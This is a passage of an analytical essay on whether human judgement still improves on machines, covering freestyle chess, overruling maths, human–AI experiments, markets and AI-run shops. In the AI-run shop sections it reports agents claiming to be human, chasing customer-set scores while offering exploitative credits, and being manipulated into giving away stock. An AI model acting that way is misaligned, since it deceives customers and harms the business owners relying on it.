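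Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, won a 2005 freestyle chess tournament in which they faced grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. They used three computers and four commercial programs, and in the final they beat a grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports speculation that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied. Their own chess ability can hardly have mattered, and Kasparov attributes their win to a "better process", by which he means their skill at making the programs look deeply into the right positions.

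The same tournament is the usual evidence that a team could beat the best machine. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, went out before the quarter-finals. Its developers told ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* that they had installed one of its two versions only two days earlier and had not fully tested it, though they reported no such problem with the other. A team running Hydra then won the second tournament, holding off a German human-machine team in the last round, as ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reported. At a later event in the series, five of the qualifiers were engines playing without human help, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. ("Engine" is the chess player's word for a program that chooses moves.)

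In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. He analyzed the teams' performances in all eight tournaments of the series, held between 2005 and 2008, and an equal number by engines alone from the same years, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4. Human-machine teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move Stockfish rated best, where chance would give about 50. But they gave slightly fewer than half of the performances with the smallest average errors, and many of the engines that did well on this measure had more thinking time than the teams. So teams were probably better than engines around 2008, but by less than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

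In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what people contributed when they played chess with the help of programs. They could steer the search towards promising moves, decide when a position deserved more time, and prepare traps for an opponent's program. Above all, they could notice where two programs' results differed and have them analyse the position again. Players knew, for example, that one program misjudged blocked pawns and that another was stronger in endgames. As the programs lost such recognisable weaknesses, players found it harder to know which to trust.

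In 2013 Cowen thought the advantage might already be ending. Some players wrote in an online forum that people had long been useless at a minute a game and no longer helped at ninety minutes a game, but still helped at a day per move. These were practitioners' opinions, and Cowen asked for systematic tests. In 2017 an engine playing alone won an online freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-machine team came third.

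Engines improved again in late 2017, when AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, beat the leading engine with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score of 64% corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo points. Free engines adopted neural networks a few years later and gained roughly another 130 points. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), professionals who prepared with these engines stopped questioning the recommended move and tried to understand it instead.

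In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, people had the best chance of adding something. Wins were common before strong engines. One veteran recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. A commenter points out in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* that in the 32nd world championship, no player except the one who finished last won or lost more than two games. If both sides play almost perfectly and perfect chess is a draw, neither a person nor a machine can show an advantage. A long run of draws therefore means there is little left to add in chess, but it doesn't show that a person could add nothing in a harder game.

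Programs now even choose between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches when one gets stuck. The system played better than AlphaZero alone, so diversity among engines still helped, as it had in 2005.

More people play and watch chess now than before engines surpassed human players, as Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The New Atlantis describes how the chess world followed Magnus Carlsen's title match in London while much stronger engines played each other online. Chess spectators want to watch people, and human tournaments forbid engines, whereas no such rule stops an army from using a computer. The popularity of chess is therefore not evidence that a person improves a machine's moves.

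Chess also has a fixed aim, and both players can see the whole board. People may stay useful for longer where information is missing, although Cowen cites a claim that teams of people and machines did not beat the machine at poker either, where cards are hidden.

### When overruling helps

A weaker judge can improve a stronger one's decisions. Overruling the machine helps if the person is right more often than the machine *in the cases where they overrule it*, and a person who is worse overall may still manage that. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent:

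| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72% | 18% |
| Machine wrong | 8% | 2% |

The person and the machine disagree on 18% + 8% = 26% of the questions, and the machine is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those. A person who always insists on their own answer lowers the pair's accuracy from 90% to 80%. A person who somehow insisted only when right would raise it to 98%.

Real people fall in between. If the person insists in a share *a* of the cases where they are right and the machine wrong, and in a share *b* of the cases where it is the other way round, then

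accuracy of the pair = 90% + (8% × a) − (18% × b)

Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases. In 18% of cases the machine is right and the person is wrong, and in 8% the person is right and the machine is wrong. If the person can overrule the machine by insisting, accuracy improves only if the person is more than 18/8 = 2.25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. A person who insists in half of the cases where only they are right, and in a tenth of the cases where only the machine is right, raises accuracy to 92.2%.

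If the machine improves to 99% accuracy while the person stays the same, the person is right and the machine wrong on only 0.8% of questions, while the reverse is true on 19.8%. To improve on the machine's results, the person must now be about 25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. A person who used to improve the results can therefore start to make them worse, even though their own accuracy hasn't changed.

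The 8% assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. If the person is wrong whenever the machine is, the 8% falls to zero, and good judgment about when to insist can't help. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) reviews work on image classification that found the same trade-off. Combining a person's answers with a machine's beats the alternatives as long as the gap in accuracy stays below a threshold, and the threshold is higher when their errors overlap less.

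Several people can improve accuracy when one person cannot. Suppose two people who are each right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time decide by majority vote. If all three err independently, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. When both people contradict the machine, they are right in 64% of cases. With the 99% machine, a majority vote would lower accuracy to about 96%.

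Knowing when to overrule a machine is a separate skill. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) studied it in *Modeling the Centaur* by simulating chess teams. Each team paired Maia, an engine that imitates good human club players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The team played against a third engine, and a "manager" chose between Maia's and Leela's moves when they differed.

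When the team members were roughly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela alone 35%. With a strong engine as manager, choosing between their proposed moves, the team scored up to 50%. The engine would have scored 94% playing for itself, but it judged each move as if it would also play the rest of the game, which the weaker members had to do. A neural network that had not been taught chess and never saw the proposed moves scored 54% as manager. It had learned from results which member to choose in which position. An "oracle" that could try each move in advance against the actual opponent scored 80%.

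Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. When the gap in strength was modest, both practical managers still improved on the stronger member. With larger gaps neither did, although the oracle still found gains by choosing the weaker member in a few decisive positions. The oracle does this by playing out the future before it chooses, which no real manager can do. The result supports the displacement argument in practice, because the weaker partner could still help but neither practical manager could identify when.

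### What experiments with people found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. To make results comparable across tasks, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. A positive number means that the combination did better.

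| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

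On average, AI helped people, but using whichever of the two was better alone would have worked better still. The displacement argument concerns the cases where AI was better alone, and there the loss from adding a person was larger than average. Combining the two looks more promising in creative work, where the results differ significantly from those for choosing between options. But only 34 of the 370 effects come from creative work, and the gain there could be due to chance.

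Two experiments with the same design illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

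The bird experiment also counts against the premise, because the AI was the weaker partner and still raised accuracy by nine points. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, so the better judge made the final choice in the bird task but the worse judge made it in the review task. Perhaps a strong machine could make good use of human advice if it decided when to take it. Hardly anyone tested this. Only three experiments even divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

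There are other reasons not to treat −0.54 as a general rule. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers with no expertise to contribute. Most experiments also counted every error equally, but a person who lowers average accuracy may still be well worth keeping if they catch the rare catastrophic mistake, such as an attack on the wrong country. Human reviewers also have limits in that role, however.

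Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. A typical participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback in any of their experiments.

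Compared with the better partner alone, the average effect was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may sound equally convincing whether the machine is right or wrong, so people need to see the outcomes before they can use it.

Berger and colleagues say that this is a correlation. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, and the figure of +0.30 rests on 24 measured effects, with an interval that includes zero. They also examined three studies that recorded every answer. Participants in those studies learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to go by. This is sensible, but it improves the pair's performance by making the person intervene less. Learning also requires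 prompt and accurate feedback, which commanders rarely get. Stock analysts who work with machines get more of it, though share prices provide noisy feedback.

### Physicians and language models

The best case for keeping people comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases from an online platform, for which physicians had supplied over 40,000 diagnoses, and gave them to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models each ranked possible diseases for each case. A formula then combined the rankings, giving a disease more points the higher it was ranked and the more accurate the physician or model that listed it had been on other cases.

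Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding one physician improved every model, and adding more improved them further. The models left the correct disease off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in about a third of those cases. Models tended to share mistakes with one another more than with physicians.

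This works better than in the yes-or-no example because there are tens of thousands of diseases to choose from. Two judges who are both wrong will usually name different diseases, so points for wrong answers are spread out while points for the correct answer add up. Many military and business decisions are similarly open-ended, but few have an agreed right answer that could be used to calculate the weights.

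The cases were selected for teaching, which probably left out both routine complaints and the strangest illnesses, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for a real clinic. The models are also old. The strongest model gained least from human help and the weakest gained most, so the benefit has probably shrunk as models have improved, as it did in chess. How fast it shrinks depends on whether newer models stop making the mistakes that physicians catch.

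Human help can take less time and money if a second person is consulted only when the first disagrees with the machines. Zöller and colleagues mention such a scheme for physicians. In the earlier example of two people and a machine that is right 90% of the time, it is as accurate as a full vote, at 92.8%, but the second person reviews only 26% of the questions. The scheme would help a staff planning next month's campaign a good deal, though it would be of little use to an air-defence crew with seconds to react.

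The physicians in the study gave their opinions, which were weighted by a formula, and none of them could veto the result. In the experiments where a person had the final say over a better machine, the pair usually did worse than the machine alone. People may therefore keep contributing to the work long after the point where letting any one of them make the final decision would reduce accuracy.

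## Trading, fund management and running a business

A trader whose judgements are more accurate than other people's should gain wealth at their expense and so have more to stake next time. People who judge worse run out of money, so nobody needs to dismiss them. Economists call this market selection, and in the displacement argument it is the basis for predicting that profits earned under human leadership will become rare.

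### How markets punish worse judgement

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms can succeed without understanding why. Those that make a profit survive, whether through insight or luck, and others copy them, so the survivors eventually look as if they had planned well. Milton Friedman applied similar reasoning to speculators in 1953. Those who misjudge prices tend to buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually stop influencing the market. But Alchian's condition for survival is too weak to support the displacement argument, because a firm only has to make a profit, which is easier than making the largest possible one. A second-best firm can survive until competitors push its prices below its costs.

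Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when market selection holds. In a small example of market selection, two traders start with equal wealth and bet in every round on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. The first trader believes the chance is 60%, and the second believes it is 55%. They can buy one kind of ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and another that pays a dollar if it does not. Both save the same fraction of their wealth and maximise its expected logarithm, so they care about percentage gains and losses. Their best plan is to divide their money between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The first trader puts 60% on the event and 40% against it, while the second puts 55% on it and 45% against.

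Both pay the same prices, so the prices cancel out when one compares their fortunes. Whenever the event happens, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 0.55/0.60, or 0.917. Whenever it does not happen, the factor is 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. A loss of 8.3% in six rounds out of ten and a gain of 12.5% in the other four may seem to balance, but they compound, and after ten such rounds the ratio has dropped to 0.95. The average change per round, on a logarithmic scale, is

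0.6 × ln(0.55/0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ −0.0051

The second trader's relative wealth therefore typically halves about every 136 rounds (ln 2 / 0.0051). After 1,000 rounds, this trader typically owns about 0.6% of the total.

Luck can hide the difference for a long time. The worse judge is still ahead about 30% of the time after 100 rounds, and about 6% of the time after 1,000. Losses are also much slower when the error is small. A trader who puts the probability at 50% loses half their relative wealth about every 34 rounds, while one who puts it at 59% takes more than 3,300 rounds to lose half.

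How long this takes depends on how often traders find out who was right. The 136 rounds take a little over two hours if traders bet once a minute, but 136 years if each bet is an investment whose result takes a year to emerge.

Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result for complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event. In these markets, who keeps any wealth in the long run depends only on how accurate people's beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitude to risk. Patience can outweigh accuracy. If the better judge in the example spends 2% of their wealth each round and the worse judge spends 1%, the worse judge ends up with nearly everything. Blume and Easley also found that, among traders who learn from experience, those who start with fewer possibilities to consider have an advantage if the truth is one of them, so a specialist with a narrow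 but correct view can outlast a more flexible learner.

Their theorem applies to whoever owns the money. A person who bets exactly as a better machine recommends counts as having accurate beliefs under the theorem, and so survives in the market. Market selection could therefore remove human judgement from trading while leaving human owners as rich as before.

### How worse traders survive

Blume and Easley found that market selection can fail when markets are incomplete, as all real ones are. A retailer may know better than anyone which pastries will sell on a certain street, but no exchange lets the retailer bet on it. Selection can also fail because an investor who wrongly expects high returns may save more than a realistic one and so become richer.

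Bradford De Long and colleagues studied noise traders, who trade on beliefs unrelated to an investment's real value. In a 1990 model, they showed that such traders can make prices so unpredictable that better-informed traders avoid betting heavily against them, because a wrong price can get worse before the error is corrected. In a 1991 paper, they showed that overconfident traders can grow richer than accurate ones by taking risks that the accurate ones avoid.

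A repeated bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time illustrates the second result:

| Trader | Believed chance of winning | Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, maximises log wealth | 60% | 20% | +2.0% |
| Accurate but very cautious | 60% | 5% | +0.9% |
| Somewhat overconfident | 65% | 30% | +1.5% |
| Very overconfident | 70% | 40% | −0.2% |

A somewhat overconfident trader judges worse than a cautious one but gets richer faster, while a very overconfident trader slowly goes broke. An accurate machine could fall behind a bolder person, as the cautious trader does, if its owners tightly limit how much risk it takes.

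De Long and colleagues assumed in their 1991 model that the noise traders were too small to move prices. Leonid Kogan and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2006. In their model, a moderately optimistic trader could still outlast an accurate but cautious one. They also found that irrational traders could keep affecting prices even when they owned almost nothing, because some prices depend heavily on rare outcomes in which those traders would become rich. Friedman had assumed that traders who lose their money also lose their influence.

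Even a machine with perfect judgement may earn little once everyone has one. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough for traders to cover the cost of their research by correcting them. Suppose traders can earn $100 million a year in total by correcting prices, and the necessary research costs each firm $1 million a year. Firms will keep entering until there are about 100, each barely covering its costs. If AI reduces the cost of research to $100,000, more firms enter and correct prices sooner, so there is less left to earn.

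In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders who do no research end up as well off as those who do, after costs. Today, the traders who do no research could be people who buy an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market and makes no forecasts. They do not have to outperform the machines, because they buy and sell at prices that the machines' trading has already corrected. Investors can therefore decline to compete, which makes them an exception to the displacement argument's premise that everyone must use the best method or lose.

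### Trading in millionths of a second

Selection should be fastest in high-speed trading, where firms find out within a fraction of a second who was right. Much of it consists of races. Suppose a share's price should rise because a related price has just risen on another exchange. For an instant, some offers to sell the share are still at the old price. Each seller sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to buy. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival, so the first one wins. This is called latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

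Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records covered 2.2 billion messages about shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

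There was about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies, and these races made up about a fifth of all trading. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long. Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses, so they were mostly racing one another.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can change. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total value at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They estimated that other investors paid for this through a hidden charge of about 0.005% on their trades, or £50 per £1 million.

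Machines have completely displaced people from this kind of trading, mainly through speed rather than better judgement. All the firms racing to make a trade read roughly the same signal and draw the same conclusion, so the one with the fastest connection wins. People at these firms still choose the markets, write or approve the strategies and set limits on losses in advance, and the firms' owners keep the profits.

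The races also depend on exchange rules that people wrote. Eric Budish has long proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together in an auction. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then hardly ever matter. Aquilina, Budish and a colleague estimate that a market without latency arbitrage would be 17% cheaper for investors who want to trade at once. Firms would compete less on speed under Budish's proposal, but people would not get their old jobs back, because an auction every tenth of a second would still be far too fast for a human trader.

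### What floor traders still added

Those old jobs were on trading floors, where brokers met in person and shouted or signalled their orders. The New York Stock Exchange had several thousand people on its floor around 2000 and only several hundred by 2020. By then it was the only American exchange that still ran a floor for trading shares alongside its electronic system, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*

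The pandemic then provided an unusual test of how floor traders affect the quality of trading. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) describes how the exchange's parent company announced on 18 March 2020 that it would close the floor, after several employees had tested positive for COVID-19. Trading went fully electronic on 23 March, and the floor partly reopened on 26 May with far fewer people. Because the floor closed for health reasons and not because its traders were doing badly, a change in the quality of trading was more likely to be due to their absence.

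March 2020 was also one of the most turbulent months in stock market history, and trading got worse nearly everywhere. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, therefore compared how trading changed in stocks that lost their floor traders and in a control group over the same period. The stocks that lost their floor traders did worse. Their spreads (the gap between the prices at which one can immediately buy and sell) widened, and their prices strayed further from the level to which they soon returned. These pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023).

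Dominik Roesch gave the university two explanations. People on a floor pass on information that an electronic system does not carry, and clients can give a broker some freedom to decide when and how to trade. A broker might learn from a conversation that somebody wants to buy many shares, and put that person in touch with a seller without alerting the whole market. Brogaard and colleagues also compared the two partial reopenings, which differed in who could return, and concluded that the benefit came from meeting in person.

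So people improved a market in which machines were already faster and did most of the trading. The floor traders complemented the machines, at least for some orders. But the market still worked without the floor traders, and pricing errors rose by only a few per cent. Reuters reported in May 2020 that the exchange had not lost significant trading share to rivals while the floor was closed. The exchange's own study found that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, though the exchange has an interest in promoting its floor. Even if that figure is right, the savings were spread over so many investors that few had a reason to take their orders elsewhere. Competition may therefore not reward people for a real contribution, just as it can leave them in place when they are slightly worse than machines.

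### Hedge funds and stock analysts

In fund management, it takes much longer to find out who was right. Suppose one manager is better than another by two percentage points a year, and the difference between their returns typically varies by ten points from year to year. To be reasonably sure that the gap is not luck (two standard errors), an investor needs (2 × 10/2)² = 100 years of results. Investors move their money long before that, often to managers who were recently lucky.

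*Man vs. machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison of people and rules in this business. It covers hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, from 1996 to 2014, before language models. Systematic funds traded by fixed rules with little or no daily human intervention, while managers of discretionary funds made their own decisions. After adjustment for risk, the two kinds performed about equally well. Some large investors still avoided systematic funds altogether, and Harvey and colleagues found nothing in the results to justify this.

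LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, gives alpha figures from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 9,137 funds. Alpha is the annual return left after subtracting fees and what an investor could have earned by taking common market risks. Among funds that mainly traded shares, systematic funds had an alpha of 1.1% and discretionary funds 1.2%. Among macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates and currencies, systematic funds had an alpha of 4.9% and discretionary funds 1.6%.

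A gap of 3.3 points a year compounds to about 80% over eighteen and a half years. Yet managers of discretionary macro funds kept finding clients. If selection were as strong as the displacement argument requires, almost all of these funds should have closed by 2014. Harvey has advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, since 2005, so he had some interest in a result that favored them.

Funds called "systematic" are also not necessarily led by machines. People chose what these funds would trade, wrote the rules, tested them on old data and switched them off when they stopped working. The machines mostly carried out the trades, and the profits went to the funds' investors and, through fees, to the people who ran the funds.

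Stock analysts are a better test of judgement because they publish forecasts about companies that can later be compared with what happened. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an "AI analyst" trained on company reports, industry trends and data about the wider economy. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. Its advantage was greatest where there was a great deal of public information. People did better when a forecast depended on knowing how an industry works, for example when a firm's value lay in patents or brands, or when it was close to bankruptcy.

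Cao and colleagues then gave the machine the human forecasts as well. The combined model was more accurate than the machine alone in most years and made far fewer extreme errors. It also beat 57.8% of the analysts' individual forecasts, as they report in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). A score of 50% would have meant that it did no better than the typical analyst, so its lead was moderate. Analysts may also have reason to publish forecasts they do not quite believe, since companies prefer to talk to analysts who are optimistic about them. Some of the forecasts the machine beat may therefore not have reflected what the analysts thought.

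The machine's lead over the analysts in this study shrank when analysts gained access to "alternative data", such as satellite pictures of car parks, and their employers had built AI tools of their own. Cao and colleagues conclude that such professions are heading for a partnership of people and machines. But they began this work several years before publication, and their AI analyst was much less capable than current language models, which can read a bankruptcy filing or a patent themselves. Also, as in the study of physicians, a model weighed people's opinions, and no person made the final decision. Analysts who work this way still contribute but lose some control over the work.

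### Language models as traders

Trials with real money have so far been too short to show whether language models can trade well. In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a cryptocurrency's price. After about two and a half weeks, two models had made a profit and four had lost a third or more of their money. Each model had a single account and traded with borrowed money in a volatile market, so another two weeks might have produced a different winner. The contest was better evidence of recklessness than of skill, because a careful trader would not lose that much so quickly.

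Betting on future events is easier to evaluate, because each question has an answer and a portfolio can spread money across many questions. FutureSearch's gain on Kalshi suggests that machines can do this profitably, but it comes from a single portfolio over three months.

Better forecasting by AI systems does not translate directly into profit. If a ticket that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, and a machine correctly estimates the chance at 60%, buying or selling it yields no profit on average. To profit, a trader has to be more accurate than the price, which already reflects the judgement of everyone else who has traded. For the displacement argument, the lack of any proven advantage over the market price on ForecastBench therefore matters more than parity with superforecasters.

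If models come to forecast better than market prices do, the first firms to use them will profit, mostly at the expense of people who bet on their own judgement. But thousands of other customers can rent the same models, and their bets will move prices towards the same estimates. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the profit from forecasting would then shrink to roughly the cost of running the model. Only those with something their rivals lacked, such as private data, a faster connection or a model that was not for sale, would earn more. If most firms relied on the same few models, they would share the same mistakes, and a person who knew something missing from the models' data could bet against all of them at once.

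In all these trials, people chose the model, decided how much to risk and where, and kept whatever it earned. The models took over only the choice of individual trades.

### AI-run vending machines

Running a business is the slowest of the three tests and the closest to leadership. A trading system chooses among known assets at known prices, while a shop manager has to decide what to sell, to whom, and how to attract customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has run most of the public trials. It puts AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email, web browsers and payment cards) in charge of businesses to test what the agents can do.

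Its first real business was a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. The agent, called Claudius, at first lost money, and employees talked it into steep discounts. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, revised the instructions and added tools. Anthropic reports that the shop then did better, but because it made all these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

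According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by that month, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents could handle small tasks, but they planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. After one customer asked an agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, the agent concentrated on raising the scores while offering customers credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

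Reporters at The Wall Street Journal quickly manipulated the machine in their newsroom, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they got it to give away its entire stock and that it went bankrupt. A business deals with people who look for its mistakes and gain from them, which most tests of forecasting or diagnosis leave out. One weakness that customers can exploit repeatedly may cost a business more than good judgement earns it everywhere else.

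### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock of books, candles, games and food, designed the logo and the interior, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants. The founders acknowledge in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) that people signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute.

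Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites The New York Times. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last less than seven months. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Employees had arrived late 27 times with no consequence beyond a friendly message. Luna had also posted one employee's salary where the others could read it.

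Many new shops run by people lose money in their first months, so an early loss does not show that an AI manages worse than a person. Andon Labs did not open a second shop for comparison, with a human manager and the same budget and rent. The founders signed the lease, which alone comes to $270,000 over three years, and they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. But the AI let the shop close because everyone was on holiday, which no experienced manager would have done.

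How far Luna led the business is also doubtful. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, speaks of zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* lists orders, art deals and schedule changes that no person approved in advance, though it also says that Luna reported a broken checkout tool to a human "Board". But Kaia Rivera, an employee, told The New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," according to Entrepreneur.

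The first dismissal by Luna, an AI store manager, still depended heavily on people. In August 2026, news sites reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs supplied the policy and asked Luna to review the employee's record against it. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

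The shop's employees work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna receives no salary. Asked about compensation, Luna told Sherwood News that whether it should own equity was "probably above my pay grade". Andon Labs would keep any profit, but the shop is losing money, so the company pays for the losses and receives data and publicity in return. It plans to keep the shop running for the full three years, which largely protects it from the market selection that would close an ordinary shop.

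### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor tables, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. Some days the café had too much bread, and other days it had none for sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it.

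By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, and Andon Labs hoped that the business would settle down, but it did not in the first seven months. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. A machine manager can therefore be too expensive for a small business even without a salary.

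Mona had a record of every pastry the café threw away, but none of the customers who left without buying food. Many pastries went unsold in the summer, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), this reduced waste, but the display case was still empty in November, after Andon Labs had switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model. The barista Rubel Ali described office workers and families who came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

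Floor traders, analysts and Ali all had an advantage over machines because they knew things the machines had no data on, such as what a client was willing to accept or why a customer had left. This advantage does not depend on better signal processing, and it would shrink if Andon Labs put a camera at the door or had Mona ask the baristas every evening what customers had wanted. Engineers can also work on the agents' memory limits. The trials are therefore good evidence that the agents of 2025 and 2026 could not run a small shop profitably, but much weaker evidence about later agents.

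For now, people who use AI for part of their business seem to do better than AI agents that run a whole one. When the only server at a family restaurant in Spring, Texas, walked out, the owner, Abbas Zoeb, replaced the job with software that takes orders and answers the telephone in seven languages for about $300 a month. Zoeb claims in FOX 26 Houston's *Spring restaurant turns to AI host to stay afloat* that he saves or wins back $9,650 a month, including about $3,500 for the server's pay. Nobody has checked his figures, and he is an unusual restaurant owner because he used to be a Google engineer. But he still decides what the restaurant does and keeps what it earns. He will not hire another server, and the kitchen staff now receive all the tips.

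## Combat tasks that machines have taken over

Navies and armies let machines make some firing decisions decades before anyone let a language model run a shop, because a warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. Machines have taken over the most work in missile defence, where people often only watch, and the least in holding ground.

### Seconds to decide

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. With heights in metres, a radar can first see a target at roughly

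distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

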